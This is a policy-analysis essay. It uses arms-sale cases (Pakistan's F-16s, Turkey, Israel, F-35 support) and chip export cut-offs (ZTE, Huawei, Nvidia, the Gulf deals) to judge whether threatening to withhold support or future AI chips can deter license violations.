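In 1990 the United States stopped delivering F-16s to Pakistan because of the country's nuclear program, keeping 28 jets that Pakistan had paid for or was still paying for. Pakistan continued the program and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, and in 2006 it agreed to sell Pakistan F-16s again.

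The new sale came with much stricter conditions. Pakistan had to keep the aircraft at approved bases, where American teams monitored their security. In July 2019, the US government proposed a $125 million support package that included 60 contractors to help oversee the F-16s. The arrangement resembled the on-site supervision of exported supercomputers in the 1980s.

The monitoring did not secure full compliance. *U.S. News & World Report* reported in December 2019 that the State Department had written to Pakistan's air force chief to complain that Pakistan had moved F-16s and American missiles to unapproved bases. Pakistan had justified the moves as national defense after clashing with India that February. The United States kept supporting the jets and approved another $450 million for their upkeep in 2022. Adding inspectors does little to improve compliance if violations lead only to a letter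 of complaint.

Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023) reports that Pakistan made notable but narrow concessions to preserve supply and maintenance for its F-16s. Pakistan also bought more arms from China, which has supplied over 40 percent of Pakistan's arms imports since the 1960s. The two countries now build fighters together. Chinese weapons were a poor substitute during the Cold War, but they have improved since.

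### Turkey and Israel

Congress imposed an arms embargo on Turkey in 1975, after Turkish troops occupied part of Cyprus. In response, Turkey halted American operations at several bases, and it kept its troops in Cyprus. The resulting shortage of arms also encouraged Turkey to build its own arms industry. The Stimson Center says the share of defense equipment Turkey buys abroad has since fallen from 70 to 30 percent.

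The supply of new aircraft has given the United States more influence. In 2019 it removed Turkey from the F-35 fighter program for buying Russian S-400 air-defense missiles, and withheld jets Turkey had already paid for. Turkey kept the missiles but did not activate them, partly to protect a separate request for F-16s. In January 2024, Turkey's parliament approved Sweden's membership of NATO after a long delay, and within days the United States approved the sale of 40 new F-16s and 79 upgrade kits. Turkey later dropped the kits because its own industry could do the work, so it needed the United States much more for new jets than for upgrades to old ones.

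Israel's dealings with China are a closer parallel to a license condition that bars certain customers. Israel canceled the sale of a radar aircraft to China in 2000 under American pressure. In 2005, Washington suspended cooperation with Israel on several weapons projects, including the F-35, because of a dispute over Israeli drones in China. Israel agreed to give the United States a say over future sales. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group that favors cutting arms sales, quotes an Israeli official who said the country had no choice but to comply because it received $2 billion a year in American military aid.

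The demand on Israel was specific, and Israel could meet it by giving up some business. The other buyers would have had to end a war or a nuclear program, which is a much larger concession. But Israel also feared losing aid and future weapons, so the case is better evidence that cutting off supply works than that cutting off support does.

### How the F-35 depends on its supplier

The F-35 is a stealth fighter built mainly by the American company Lockheed Martin. Its owners depend on centralized U.S. systems even for data they need in combat. TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* explains that Lockheed and the engine maker Pratt & Whitney keep important rights to technical data. Many electronic units are sealed and must go to designated facilities for repair. The jets' complexity makes smuggled parts a poor alternative. Parts shortages often ground even American F-35s.

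A network called ALIS, which its successor ODIN is gradually replacing, manages parts and maintenance. It also delivers mission data files, which help the aircraft identify enemy radars and avoid them. The process works as follows:

1. American-controlled facilities prepare and test files containing information about radars and other threats.
2. The owner loads the files through ALIS or ODIN before a mission.
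3. The aircraft compares the signals it receives with those in the files and plots a route that makes detection less likely.
4. After landing, it uploads what it recorded, which analysts can use to improve the files.

An F-35 can still fly without new mission data files, but it becomes more vulnerable as enemies change their defenses. An AI chip with an old driver faces a similar danger only from attackers who exploit unpatched security flaws.

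Foreign buyers pay for an American unit that prepares their mission data, but US policy bars them from running independent tests outside the United States. The aviation writer Bill Sweetman, quoted by TWZ, says that in 2009 the United States refused Britain's request for its own laboratory to reprogram the aircraft.

Israel negotiated much more freedom. It can operate outside ALIS and ODIN, install its own software and do the most extensive maintenance itself, though it still needs parts from abroad. *US quickly updated Israeli F-35s after Hamas attack, officials say* (Losey, 2023) reports that the F-35 program rushed new capabilities and spare parts to Israel after the October 2023 attack. A supplier can therefore reward a buyer with faster support, as well as punish one by stopping it.

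### The kill-switch scare of 2025

After the United States paused military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine in March 2025, European newspapers revived an old rumor that Washington could disable foreign F-35s remotely. Belgium's defense chief said he had no indication that this was possible, and the Swiss defense department said nobody could block its jets from outside. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 program also denied the rumor on March 18, according to Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch*. Nvidia faced the same question about its chips that summer.

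No evidence of such a switch has emerged, but the denials didn't address buyers' dependence on American support. In Breaking Defense's *No, there's no 'kill switch'* (2025), Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, said that cutting off parts, maintenance and computer networks would quickly hobble the jets. Enemy air defenses would be much more likely to shoot down jets that lacked software updates. Fortune (2025) similarly warned that delayed updates could make a whole fleet inoperable.

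The concern affected purchases even though the United States had not cut off any F-35 operator's support over the dispute. Portugal began reconsidering which new fighters to buy. Canada, which had planned to buy nearly 90 F-35s, kept its contract for the first 16 and reviewed the rest, partly because of a trade war with the United States. If buyers of AI chips have similar worries, they may choose another supplier or insist on more independence before they sign.

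Switching suppliers is difficult, though. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research group, argued that building a credible British force without the F-35 would take a decade and vast investment. He also thought that allies who rely on American intelligence, communications and munitions have bigger problems than the F-35's mission data. The dependence is also mutual. Greg Bagwell, a former senior British air force officer, pointed out that BAE earned 42 percent of its revenue in the United States in 2023, which reflects how closely the two countries' arms industries are connected.

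The United States paused aid to Ukraine for only about a week, lifting the pause on March 11, when Ukraine accepted its proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. That was too short for a lack of maintenance to disable much equipment, but Ukraine lost access to American intelligence immediately. The threat of losing future weapons may also have influenced Ukraine's decision to accept the ceasefire.

In October 2026, Ukrainian forces found that terminals for SpaceX's military satellite service stopped working properly above about 160 kilometers an hour, which immediately disrupted fast drones. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the US military and ultimately President Trump decided such limits (Marinero 2026, *The F-35's Software Dependencies*). Trump denied ordering the restriction (Kauffmann 2026, *Ukraine Just Exposed the Weakness in Canada's F-35 Gamble*). A satellite operator can change its service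 while customers are using it, but Nvidia can't do the same to most chips it has already delivered.

### What the statistics show

Individual cases can mislead because writers tend to choose the dramatic ones. Sislin (1994), in *Arms as Influence*, compiled 191 American attempts to use arms transfers to influence recipients between 1950 and 1992. The study classified each attempt as a success or a failure and tested 16 circumstances that might explain the result. It used a logit model, which has the form

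log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

*P* is the chance of success, each *x* measures one circumstance, and each *b* shows how that circumstance changes the odds when the others stay the same. The constant *a* sets the starting point.

According to the Cato Institute, Sislin counted 80 of the 191 attempts as successes, or 42 percent. Success was more likely when the United States offered rewards, sought a change in foreign policy, dealt with a civilian government or supplied more of the recipient's arms. It was also more likely in the first half of the Cold War. If a circumstance doubled the overall odds of 80 successes to 111 failures, the chance of success would rise from 42 to 59 percent.

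The Cato Institute argues that Sislin's count of successes is too generous, and objects that it includes only immediate benefits. In 30 of the successes, the United States was using arms to obtain access to bases or raw materials, or to encourage more weapons sales. Without these, 50 of 161 attempts succeeded, or 31 percent. But some such exchanges are relevant to chips, because a buyer that admits inspectors in return for its next shipment is also making a trade.

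In *US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation* (2011), Sullivan, Tessman and Li studied aid rather than explicit threats. They compared American military aid from 1990 to 2004 with how cooperatively governments behaved toward the United States, measured from records of events between the countries. They controlled for how similar each government's preferences already were to America's, and used several methods to allow for the possibility that cooperation also affects aid.

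More military aid generally went with less cooperation. Sullivan also finds, in *Is Military Aid an Effective Tool for U.S. Foreign Policy?*, that recipients cooperated less than countries that received no aid, although some became more cooperative as their aid increased. The United States didn't punish defiance either. It often increased aid after a recipient cooperated less and tended to reduce it after a recipient cooperated more. Sullivan's explanation is that the United States may need a recipient's bases, intelligence or military help more than the recipient needs American aid.

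These results are a reason not to assume that dependence produces obedience, but they don't measure the effect of threatening to stop repairs. A government that opposed the United States on most issues could also get a low cooperation score even if it kept its promises about a particular weapon. A buyer of AI chips only has to meet its license conditions, whatever its government's wider foreign policy.

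There is some evidence that dependence on an arms supplier affects a buyer's behavior. Kinsella's *Arms Transfer Dependence and Foreign Policy Conflict* (1998) proposed that weapons shipments encourage aggressive behavior, while dependence on one supplier restrains it because the supplier might stop deliveries during a crisis. According to Sadykova's master's thesis, *Do Arms Have Influence?* (2016), Kinsella's results supported the restraining effect. Sadykova's own analysis links American aircraft transfers, especially of transport planes, to greater cooperation, but finds no such link for some other weapons. It measures the weapons' capabilities rather than their need for maintenance, so it can't show whether maintenance explains the difference.

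Newer work pays more attention to how buyers respond. Spindel (2023) uses archives in *Arms for influence?* to show how weaker allies can obtain more arms by complaining of mistreatment, because the stronger partner worries about its reputation with other allies. Taiwan succeeded with this tactic during the Cold War, but Pakistan, which had a weaker record of loyalty, did not. An important chip buyer in the Gulf could similarly argue that cutting it off would make other countries doubt American technology.

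*The Risks and Rewards of Arms and Influence* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation on Iraq and Pakistan, finds that a buyer's response to a cut-off depends on whether it has another supplier and whether it thinks the original one is committed to its security. It describes four responses: giving in, bargaining, enduring the shortage and switching suppliers. Only the first clearly gives the supplier what it wants. The Institute for Global Affairs' *Does the Security Assistance the US Provides Really Work?* (2026) nevertheless concludes from the literature that military aid works best when it has conditions. It argues that Washington avoids imposing them because partners can threaten to turn to US rivals.

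### Threats that leave no record

All these studies face selection bias because the cases available for study differ systematically from those that are missing. If a buyer considers breaking a promise but decides not to risk losing support, there may be no threat, dispute or public record. The buyers in the data are those whom this risk did not deter. They may be unusually determined, so later threats against them often fail.

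*Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (Fearon 1994) examines this problem in military crises. Before challenging another government, a government usually considers its opponent's visible strength. Governments that still challenge a strong opponent are likely to care a great deal about the issue, which makes them hard to stop.

A simple calculation shows how much the missing cases could matter. Let *q* be the share of tempted buyers whom the risk deters before they act, and *r* the share of the rest who give in after an explicit threat. The share who comply because of either is

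*E* = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *r*

A study of explicit threats measures only *r*, the share of threatened buyers who give in. *E* is the share of all tempted buyers who comply, including those who give in before any threat is made. If *r* is 31 percent, as in the Cato Institute's version of Sislin's data, and nobody gives in beforehand, *E* is also 31 percent. If the risk silently deters half of tempted buyers and 31 percent of the rest give in when threatened, *E* is about 66 percent. Researchers can't tell which figure is right just by counting more public disputes.

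Other biases can make threats look more effective than they are. Governments may avoid threatening buyers they expect to resist, as may have happened with Saudi Arabia's maintenance. They may also claim credit for policy changes a buyer would have made anyway, possibly including Indonesia's decision to admit peacekeepers. The statistical methods in the 2011 aid study can correct for some differences between countries that do and don't receive aid, but they can't account for unrecorded threats.

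In *Military statecraft power and influence in Soviet and American arms transfer relationships*, Krause (1991) distinguishes bargaining over particular demands from slower ways of shaping a buyer's options and ideas. The slower forms are even harder to detect. For example, a data-center company that relies on American chips may never seek Chinese customers, so BIS would have no violation to investigate. The company might fear losing support, or it might simply have enough business elsewhere.

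Researchers would get better evidence by comparing operators that receive similar offers from barred customers but depend on the vendor to different degrees. If BIS recorded these offers, whether operators refused them, and how many spares each operator held, researchers could test whether those with fewer spares refused more often. But operators have little reason to report such offers honestly, and those that expect to be cut off may stock up on spares first.

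### What carries over to chips

Fighters, like airliners, need more upkeep than chips but lose relative value more slowly. A rough calculation shows how this changes the strength of each threat. If an asset fails at an annual rate *f*, and equally expensive new equipment doubles in performance every *D* years, its output after *t* years relative to new equipment is

*V* = exp(−*ft*) × 2^(−*t*/*D*)

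The first term is the earlier failure model, and the second adds the loss from falling behind. Suppose 3 percent of chips fail each year and the performance of new chips doubles every two years. After four years, failures have removed 11 percent of the chips' output, but the survivors do only a quarter as much work as new chips of the same cost. For a fighter fleet, suppose half of the working aircraft become unusable each year without support and the performance of new models doubles every 20 years. After four years, only 6 percent of the fleet can fly, but newer models have reduced the survivors' relative value by just 13 percent.

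These figures are hypothetical, but they help explain why a supplier of fighter jets can threaten to withdraw mechanics, while a chip supplier does better to threaten to withhold the next order. Turkey's and Israel's behavior also suggests that suppliers can use the prospect of future equipment to influence buyers who already have a lot of older equipment.

A chip buyer's alternatives are harder to compare than a fighter jet buyer's. A country that leaves the F-35 may need to retrain pilots and rebuild its maintenance system. A data-center company can add chips from another supplier while its Nvidia chips keep working, although it may have to rewrite software and accept worse performance. How much it needs American chips will depend on how much its customers value the difference in performance.

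License conditions are also easier to meet than many demands in the arms cases. Turning away one customer may cost a company profit, but it doesn't threaten a government's survival or require it to end a war. The Stimson Center argues that narrow conditions are less likely to push buyers toward another supplier. Sislin's results suggest that the United States should also offer rewards, such as approving the next batch of chips after a successful inspection.

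Large buyers may try to copy Israel's F-35 terms by asking for more spare parts, local repair workshops and the right to maintain software themselves. Agreeing would make the chips easier to sell, but even before the first shipment arrived, it would weaken the threat to cut off support.

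## Whether a threat to revoke is believed

A buyer that depends heavily on American chips may still ignore a threat to cut it off if it doubts that the United States would follow through. It can judge this partly from what happened to other buyers. The table lists the main cases since 2018. The US government ordered the first six cut-offs, and Nvidia made the last two decisions itself.

| What buyers lost | When | How long it lasted | What the United States gained |
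|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE: American parts, software and services | April 2018 | Three months | $1.4 billion, new management and ten years of monitoring |
| Huawei: American supplies, and later most support | May 2019 for supplies, August 2020 for support | Not reversed | No known concession |
| Huawei: laptop and phone chips from Intel and Qualcomm | May 2024 | Not reversed | No known concession |
| China: Nvidia's H20 chips | April 2025 | Three months | Part of a trade truce, and a promised 15% of revenue |
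| China: chip-design software | May 2025 | Five to six weeks | Looser Chinese export restrictions |
| COMAC: airliner engines and other parts | Late May or June 2025 | Five to six weeks | The same trade deal |
| China: licensed Nvidia chips | November 2026 | Unknown | None known |
| Four Southeast Asian countries: Nvidia servers | November 2026 | Unknown | None known |

### ZTE's broken promise

ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, is the clearest case of a company that lost American technology for breaking a specific promise. It had supplied equipment to Iran and North Korea in violation of US sanctions. In a settlement in March 2017 it agreed to pay $892 million, and BIS imposed a seven-year denial order but suspended it for as long as ZTE kept to the terms. ZTE knew what it stood to lose, but it still falsely told the government that it had disciplined or would discipline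 the employees responsible, and paid them bonuses instead, according to the U.S. Commerce Department's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018).

BIS activated the order on April 15, 2018. ZTE could no longer buy the American parts it needed and reportedly ceased operations, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Android Central's *U.S. government signs an agreement with ZTE to lift export ban* (2018) cites a Bloomberg estimate that the three-month ban cost the company more than $3 billion. The Commerce Department lifted the order in July, after ZTE paid another $1 billion, placed $400 million in escrow and replaced its entire board and senior leadership. ZTE also had to accept, for ten years, a compliance team chosen by the department and a new suspended denial order.

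The threat of a cut-off failed to deter ZTE, but the cut-off itself produced large concessions within weeks. It worked so fast because ZTE needed a constant flow of American parts to make its products. A data center that already had its chips would have lost very little in the three months the cut-off lasted.

President Trump's intervention makes the lesson of the ZTE case less clear. According to Benton Institute's *Trump administration takes major step to help Chinese firm ZTE*, he agreed to help the company to win concessions from China in trade talks, and found a personal appeal by President Xi persuasive. The talks then faltered, and the United States got strict compliance terms from ZTE but apparently not the trade concessions. Other companies could conclude that a cut-off is negotiable if their government is important enough to Washington.

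### Huawei's temporary maintenance licenses

BIS put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on the Entity List on May 16, 2019. Six days later, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn (2019), a temporary general license took effect that allowed limited maintenance work for 90 days, such as software patches for existing networks. BIS kept extending the license. At the end of that year, it covered maintaining existing networks, supporting phones and other devices that people already owned, and reporting security flaws (*Trump Administration Further Extends Huawei Temporary General License*, 2019).

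BIS was mainly protecting Huawei's customers, who included small phone companies in the rural United States. In 2020, the U.S. Commerce Department's *Department of Commerce Issues Expected Final 90-Day Extension of Temporary General License* announced another 90 days and referred to companies and individuals that had not yet moved away from Huawei equipment. The license expired on August 13, 2020, almost 15 months after it began. Thompson Hine (2020), another law firm, notes that the permissions to operate existing networks and support consumer devices lapsed. BIS kept only a permanent exception for security research on networks already in operation, according to the U.S. Commerce Department's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology* (2020).

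Huawei is the closest precedent for cutting off support to AI data centers, because BIS treated support separately from new supplies. It restricted new supplies immediately but let maintenance continue for five times as long as it first announced. An AI data center also has customers who would suffer if its vendor stopped supporting it, and some may be American. BIS would probably face similar requests for extensions, and granting them would give the owner time to stock up on parts and train its staff. But BIS eventually let the license for Huawei maintenance expire, so a buyer can't assume that extensions will continue forever.

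BIS had given some American companies licenses to keep selling Huawei less advanced products. It revoked Intel's and Qualcomm's licenses effective May 7, 2024, as both companies confirmed in investor filings (Clarke 2024, *Intel, Qualcomm confirm immediate US ban on chip sales to Huawei*). Members of Congress had demanded this after Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China. *Huawei’s licenses to buy chips from Qualcomm and Intel revoked* (Hawkins and Wasson 2024) mentions no breach of a license condition by Huawei.

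The revocation cost American companies little. Qualcomm had already said that its business with Huawei would soon shrink to nothing, and Huawei shipped only about five million computers a year, or 2 percent of the market. The case shows that BIS will revoke licenses, but it did so when Huawei was already learning to manage without the product. The government can revoke a license most easily when neither side has much left to lose, but the threat of revocation also has the least influence then.

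### Three cut-offs in the 2025 trade war

On April 9, 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on unsold stock and related commitments, according to Wccftech. On July 14, the company announced that officials had promised to approve the licenses. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia, AMD to Resume AI Chip Sales to China in US Reversal* (2025) called this a dramatic reversal, and Fortune (2025) describes it as part of a trade truce with China. The government also asked for 15 percent of the revenue.

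In late May 2025, BIS sent letters restricting sales to China by the main suppliers of the software engineers use to design and test chips before manufacture. Synopsys (2025) said it received its letter on May 29, and Cadence received one on May 23. BIS withdrew the restrictions on July 2. Both companies then said they were restoring customers' access; Export Compliance Daily (2025) reports Cadence's statement. Chinese engineers had evidently lost tools they already used, so this cut-off was closer to a loss of support than the H20 ban was.

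At about the same time, the Commerce Department stopped exports of engines for the airliners of COMAC, the Chinese aircraft maker. The ban also covered components from two other American suppliers, Honeywell and RTX, and lasted about five weeks, according to The Air Current, or about six, according to AVweb. COMAC could not build these engines itself. It still delivered its planes on schedule because it had enough parts in stock, according to Yicai Global's *US Clears Restart of Jet Engine Exports to China*.

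### Successful bargaining or weak resolve?

The United States got something from China in return for ending the 2025 cut-offs. China had restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Design Software Makers Win US Reprieve in China Trade Deal* (2025) explains that both countries eased some restrictions on critical technologies. The research firm Trivium China (2025) thought the software ban would have been disproportionately disruptive if it had lasted, and saw it as a tactic to force progress in the talks, which would mean the quick reversal was planned.

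But much of the deal restored each side's access to goods it had been able to buy a few months earlier. China's threat to withhold rare earths may have worked just as well on the United States as the American bans did on China. American companies also lost sales while the bans lasted. The public record can't show whether Washington would have kept the bans if China had refused to make concessions.

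Companies buying AI chips can see from past cut-offs that the United States is willing to withhold important technology at short notice, which makes the threat more believable. They can also see that a cut-off may end within weeks and may have nothing to do with their own conduct. When Chinese chip designers lost their software during the trade war, none could have kept it by obeying a license condition or got it back sooner by admitting inspectors. ZTE, by contrast, lost its access for breaking an agreement and regained it by paying penalties and replacing its managers. Cases like ZTE's give buyers a reason to comply with their license conditions, while trade-war cases mostly give them a reason to hold more stock.

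### The deterrence test

A buyer that cares only about money will avoid a breach if

*d* × *r* × *C* > *G*

where *d* is the chance that someone detects the breach, *r* is the chance that a cut-off follows, *C* is the buyer's loss from the cut-off and *G* is its gain from the breach. In the earlier leverage formula, *p* was how much a breach raises the chance of a cut-off. If buyers who keep their conditions are safe, *p* is simply *d* × *r*. If there is also a chance *b* of a cut-off for unrelated reasons, such as a trade war, then

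*p* = *d* × *r* × (1 − *b*)

because a buyer can't lose the same thing twice. If a company thinks it has an even chance of losing its chips whatever it does, the threat has only half its usual force.

Suppose the 10,000-chip company rents out every chip around the clock at $2 an hour. Its revenue is $175 million a year, or $526 million over three years. If it loses vendor support at the start of that period and 6 percent of its working chips fail each year, it loses about $45 million of that revenue, or 8.5 percent. The loss is $23 million if 3 percent fail each year, and $8 million at 1 percent, the rate with the best evidence.

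The $2 hourly rent is an assumption, and actual rents vary with the chip and the contract. At a 6 percent failure rate, each extra dollar an hour adds about $22 million to the loss, but the share of revenue lost stays the same. At $1.42 an hour, the 2025 estimate of what it costs to own and run an H100, the loss would be $32 million. At $4 it would be $89 million.

For recent chips, going without software updates could cost more than failures. In the H100 tests, chips that went a year without updates did 36 percent less work than identical chips with current software. If that gap opened steadily over the first year and then stayed the same, and customers paid according to the work done, the company would lose about $160 million over three years. That is close to a worst case, and for chips already two years old the loss would probably be small.

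Suppose the company had also planned to install 10,000 next-generation chips after one year, and expected to make $1.20 an hour on each after all costs. A supply cut-off would cost it $210 million in profit over the remaining two years. This loss would be bigger than the loss from failed chips as long as the new chips would have earned more than about 25 cents an hour each after all costs.

The company would turn down a barred customer worth $60 million in profit only if it thought a breach was likely enough to lead to a cut-off. The next table shows the minimum probability, assuming that *b* is zero.

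| What the company would lose | Loss over three years | Chance of detection and cut-off needed |
|---|---|---|
| Failed chips, at 6% a year | $45 million | Not even certainty is enough |
| Failed chips and missing updates, for recent chips | $205 million | 29% |
| Failed chips and the next purchase, for older chips | $255 million | 24% |
| All three | $415 million | 14% |

If the company estimates a 30 percent chance of detection and a 50 percent chance of a cut-off after detection, the combined chance of a cut-off is 15 percent. That is barely enough to deter it in the last row and not enough in the others. Better detection helps in every row except the first, where the company would gain more than it lost even if a cut-off were certain.

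These figures assume that the cut-off lasts three years, much longer than the ones in 2025. For a short cut-off, the revenue lost to failed chips is roughly

loss = *f* × *N* × *R* × *T*² / 2

where *f* is the annual failure rate, *N* the number of chips, *R* the yearly revenue from one chip and *T* the length of the cut-off in years. *T* is squared because a longer cut-off means both more dead chips and more time without each of them. At a 6 percent failure rate, a five-week cut-off would cost the company about $48,000. One as long as the H20 ban would cost about $360,000. Receiving 10,000 new chips five weeks late would cost $10 million in profit, about 200 times as much as the failures.

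A buyer that expects a revocation to be reversed quickly has almost no reason to fear losing repairs. It still has some reason to fear losing new chips, especially if it has promised them to customers by a certain date.

### Nvidia's pressure on its own customers

Nvidia can refuse to sell to a company without proving that it broke any rule, and it did so increasingly in 2026. *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report, based on three unnamed people, that by July Nvidia had drawn up a list of approved buyers and tightened its checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. More than half of its previous customers there failed to qualify. Constantin attributes the change to pressure from Washington.

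Companies left off the list could reapply if they made changes. Future supply therefore depends on a buyer's own conduct, as the deterrence test requires, and Nvidia can act much faster than BIS can bring a case. The threat also applies to customers who never needed an export license.

In early November, Udinmwen reported that Nvidia had ordered foreign cloud providers to get at least 51 percent of their revenue from outside China. One reaction was that this "will definitely hurt business". Nvidia's limit is looser than the BIS rule that took effect less than two weeks later. A company with 10,000 B200s that earned the same from each could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies and still meet Nvidia's limit, though that is nearly 15 times the computing power at which the rule requires a license.

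Nvidia then stopped selling H200 chips to China, even though the US government had approved the sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had reached an arrangement with President Trump that allowed the sales if the chips first passed through the United States, where the government collected a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). On November 17, Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, announced that shipments had ended. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) puts the sales at $2.4 billion. Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) reports that they all came in the latest quarter and that Nvidia left Chinese data centers out of its next forecast.

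On November 26 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told server makers to stop shipping machines with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) connects the halt to the new rule and says it was unclear whether it would be temporary. Nvidia has a strong reason to resume shipments. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) reports that the company's Singapore subsidiary booked $104 billion in revenue in 2025, though that includes some sales to Taiwan and China.

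The halt undermined the approved-buyer list. Dell and Supermicro told buyers in all four countries that their orders would not ship, so a Malaysian company that had given up its Chinese customers to qualify may have lost its servers anyway. The halt raises *b* in the deterrence test. Companies also need to know how to comply. An executive at a cloud provider told the Financial Times that nobody knew how to apply for the license the rule requires for providers with Chinese customers, even though the 90-day countdown had already started.

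Banks may add to the pressure on buyers. Aolani, a Singapore company, had planned to rent computing power to ByteDance. TechSpot relays that some bankers stopped issuing about $500 million in credit for the project after the disruption, and that ByteDance might withdraw. A cloud company that borrows to buy each new batch of chips can lose its financing if lenders merely suspect the chips won't arrive. Lenders have much less reason to worry that Nvidia won't repair chips already installed.

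### The Gulf agreements

In May 2025 the United States announced far larger sales to the Gulf. Under a preliminary agreement, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*. A fifth would go to the Emirati AI company G42 and the rest to American companies with data centers in the country. Saudi Arabia would start with 18,000.

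Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, argue that the threat to cut off future export licenses is the government's strongest tool for enforcing such deals, because AI chips need replacing after only three to five years. They advise against any deal unless the buyer's country gives Washington the information and continuing leverage to end its access to chips after a violation.

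The promise of American technology had already influenced G42. Lawfare reports that the company sold its stakes in Chinese firms such as ByteDance in 2024, which helped it secure a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. But a new investment vehicle took control of the assets. The UAE's national security adviser controls both that vehicle and G42, so the pressure may have changed little beyond what G42 itself owned.

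The first licenses came slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized exports of 35,000 Blackwell chips to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state company, enough for a 100-megawatt data center in each country. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that the department attached strict security and reporting requirements, and approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges. By July 2026, G42 had received only a first batch of unknown size. The United States had about as much leverage as it could expect, because most of the chips had not yet been delivered.

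The United States then gave up most of that leverage. A rule published on July 14, 2026, moved the UAE into the same export category as longstanding NATO allies, so Emirati companies can now buy AI chips without the security conditions placed on earlier shipments. According to Just Security, limits on remote use by Chinese customers also lapsed, because they existed only in the licenses. The November 2026 rule appears to restore some of these limits, because it applies based on who uses the computing power.

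The change also makes a supply cut-off politically harder. When each shipment needed a license, officials could withhold chips by delaying approval. Now the government would have to act to stop shipments, which would mean a public dispute with a partner that has supported the United States in its war with Iran. A later administration might do it, and Just Security considers the decision vulnerable to a change of leadership. But an Emirati company deciding today whether to take a doubtful customer would probably put *r* lower than it did in June.

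It isn't clear what the United States got in exchange. Emirati officials reportedly promised that G42 would become an American company with mostly American investors, which would give Washington more oversight. The UAE made no apparent new commitments on security or its relations with China. Just Security also notes that the 2025 approvals came after the UAE's national security adviser had bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff.

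#### American tenants, investment and seizure

The American companies operating in the UAE both strengthen and weaken deterrence. They would probably notice misuse of their own machines, and they have too much business at home to ignore American law. But cutting off a whole Emirati site would hurt them along with G42, much as an abrupt end to Huawei's maintenance would have hurt its American customers. Officials could avoid this by cutting off only G42's chips, provided that G42 and the American companies don't share equipment.

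The Commerce Department used chip licenses to get the UAE to honor its pledges to invest in the United States. The UAE can also threaten to withhold the remaining investment in order to keep receiving chips. The side that has already received most of what it wanted has the better position, so a government that wants to keep its leverage would release chips at the same pace as the investment arrives.

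Just Security warned in 2025 that Gulf states might try to seize the chips if AI became so important that they felt they had to control it. Under the preliminary agreement, seizing one year's deliveries would give the UAE the 400,000 chips that belong to American companies, as many as G42 would receive in four years. Cutting off support would do little to reverse that gain, because at a 3 percent failure rate only about 15,000 of the 500,000 chips would fail in the first year. If future deliveries stopped, G42 would lose 100,000 new chips a year, with each year's chips better than the last.

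Seizure would also be difficult in practice. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy recommend dividing the chips among several companies, because a government could not easily nationalize separate data centers and combine them. They also suggest joint ventures with American firms.

The war has reduced what the Gulf would lose from a supply cut-off, because a company that can't safely use more chips has less to fear from a refusal to sell them. Iranian drones and missiles have hit data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, and Amazon's servers in both countries were still offline in July 2026, more than four months after the attacks. In Just Security's model of data-center costs, a data center in the UAE earns less than one in the United States, given a six-month delay, 10 percent higher construction costs and annual war insurance of 0.5 percent of the investment.

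China is still a weak alternative for orders this large. The first announced deployment of Huawei's AI chips outside China, in Malaysia in 2025, involved only 3,000. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf Significantly Raises* nevertheless considers China a viable partner for Saudi and Emirati AI projects, and expects both countries to keep their options open. They could use Chinese suppliers for government services, for example, and buy American chips for the largest AI models.

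### Whether dependence binds buyers or drives them away

Huang has long argued that the United States should sell chips to China to deepen its dependence on American technology. Programmers who build on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, accumulate code and habits that make it hard to leave, so every sale makes the next one more likely. He says restrictions encourage Chinese rivals and shut American companies out of the market. The argument could be right even though Nvidia profits if governments accept it.

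In *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025), CNAS accepts that CUDA keeps some developers with Nvidia but doubts that the effect will last. It compares an AI chip to a generator. Once a generator is running, its manufacturer has no control over it, whereas a power company can raise its prices or cut the customer off. The owner can add other generators later and eventually replace the first one. CNAS also expects Beijing to finance its own chip industry however many American chips it can buy. If so, restrictions can't be responsible for much of China's effort to replace American chips, which also weakens Huang's argument.

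CNAS cites two American AI developers, Google and Anthropic, as proof that leaving Nvidia is possible. Google trains its models on chips of its own design, and Anthropic has moved most of its work to chips from Amazon and Google. These examples are weaker evidence about foreign buyers, because a Gulf company that switched to Amazon's or Google's chips would still be using American technology and have to obey BIS. To escape American pressure, it would need a supplier outside BIS's reach with enough good chips to sell.

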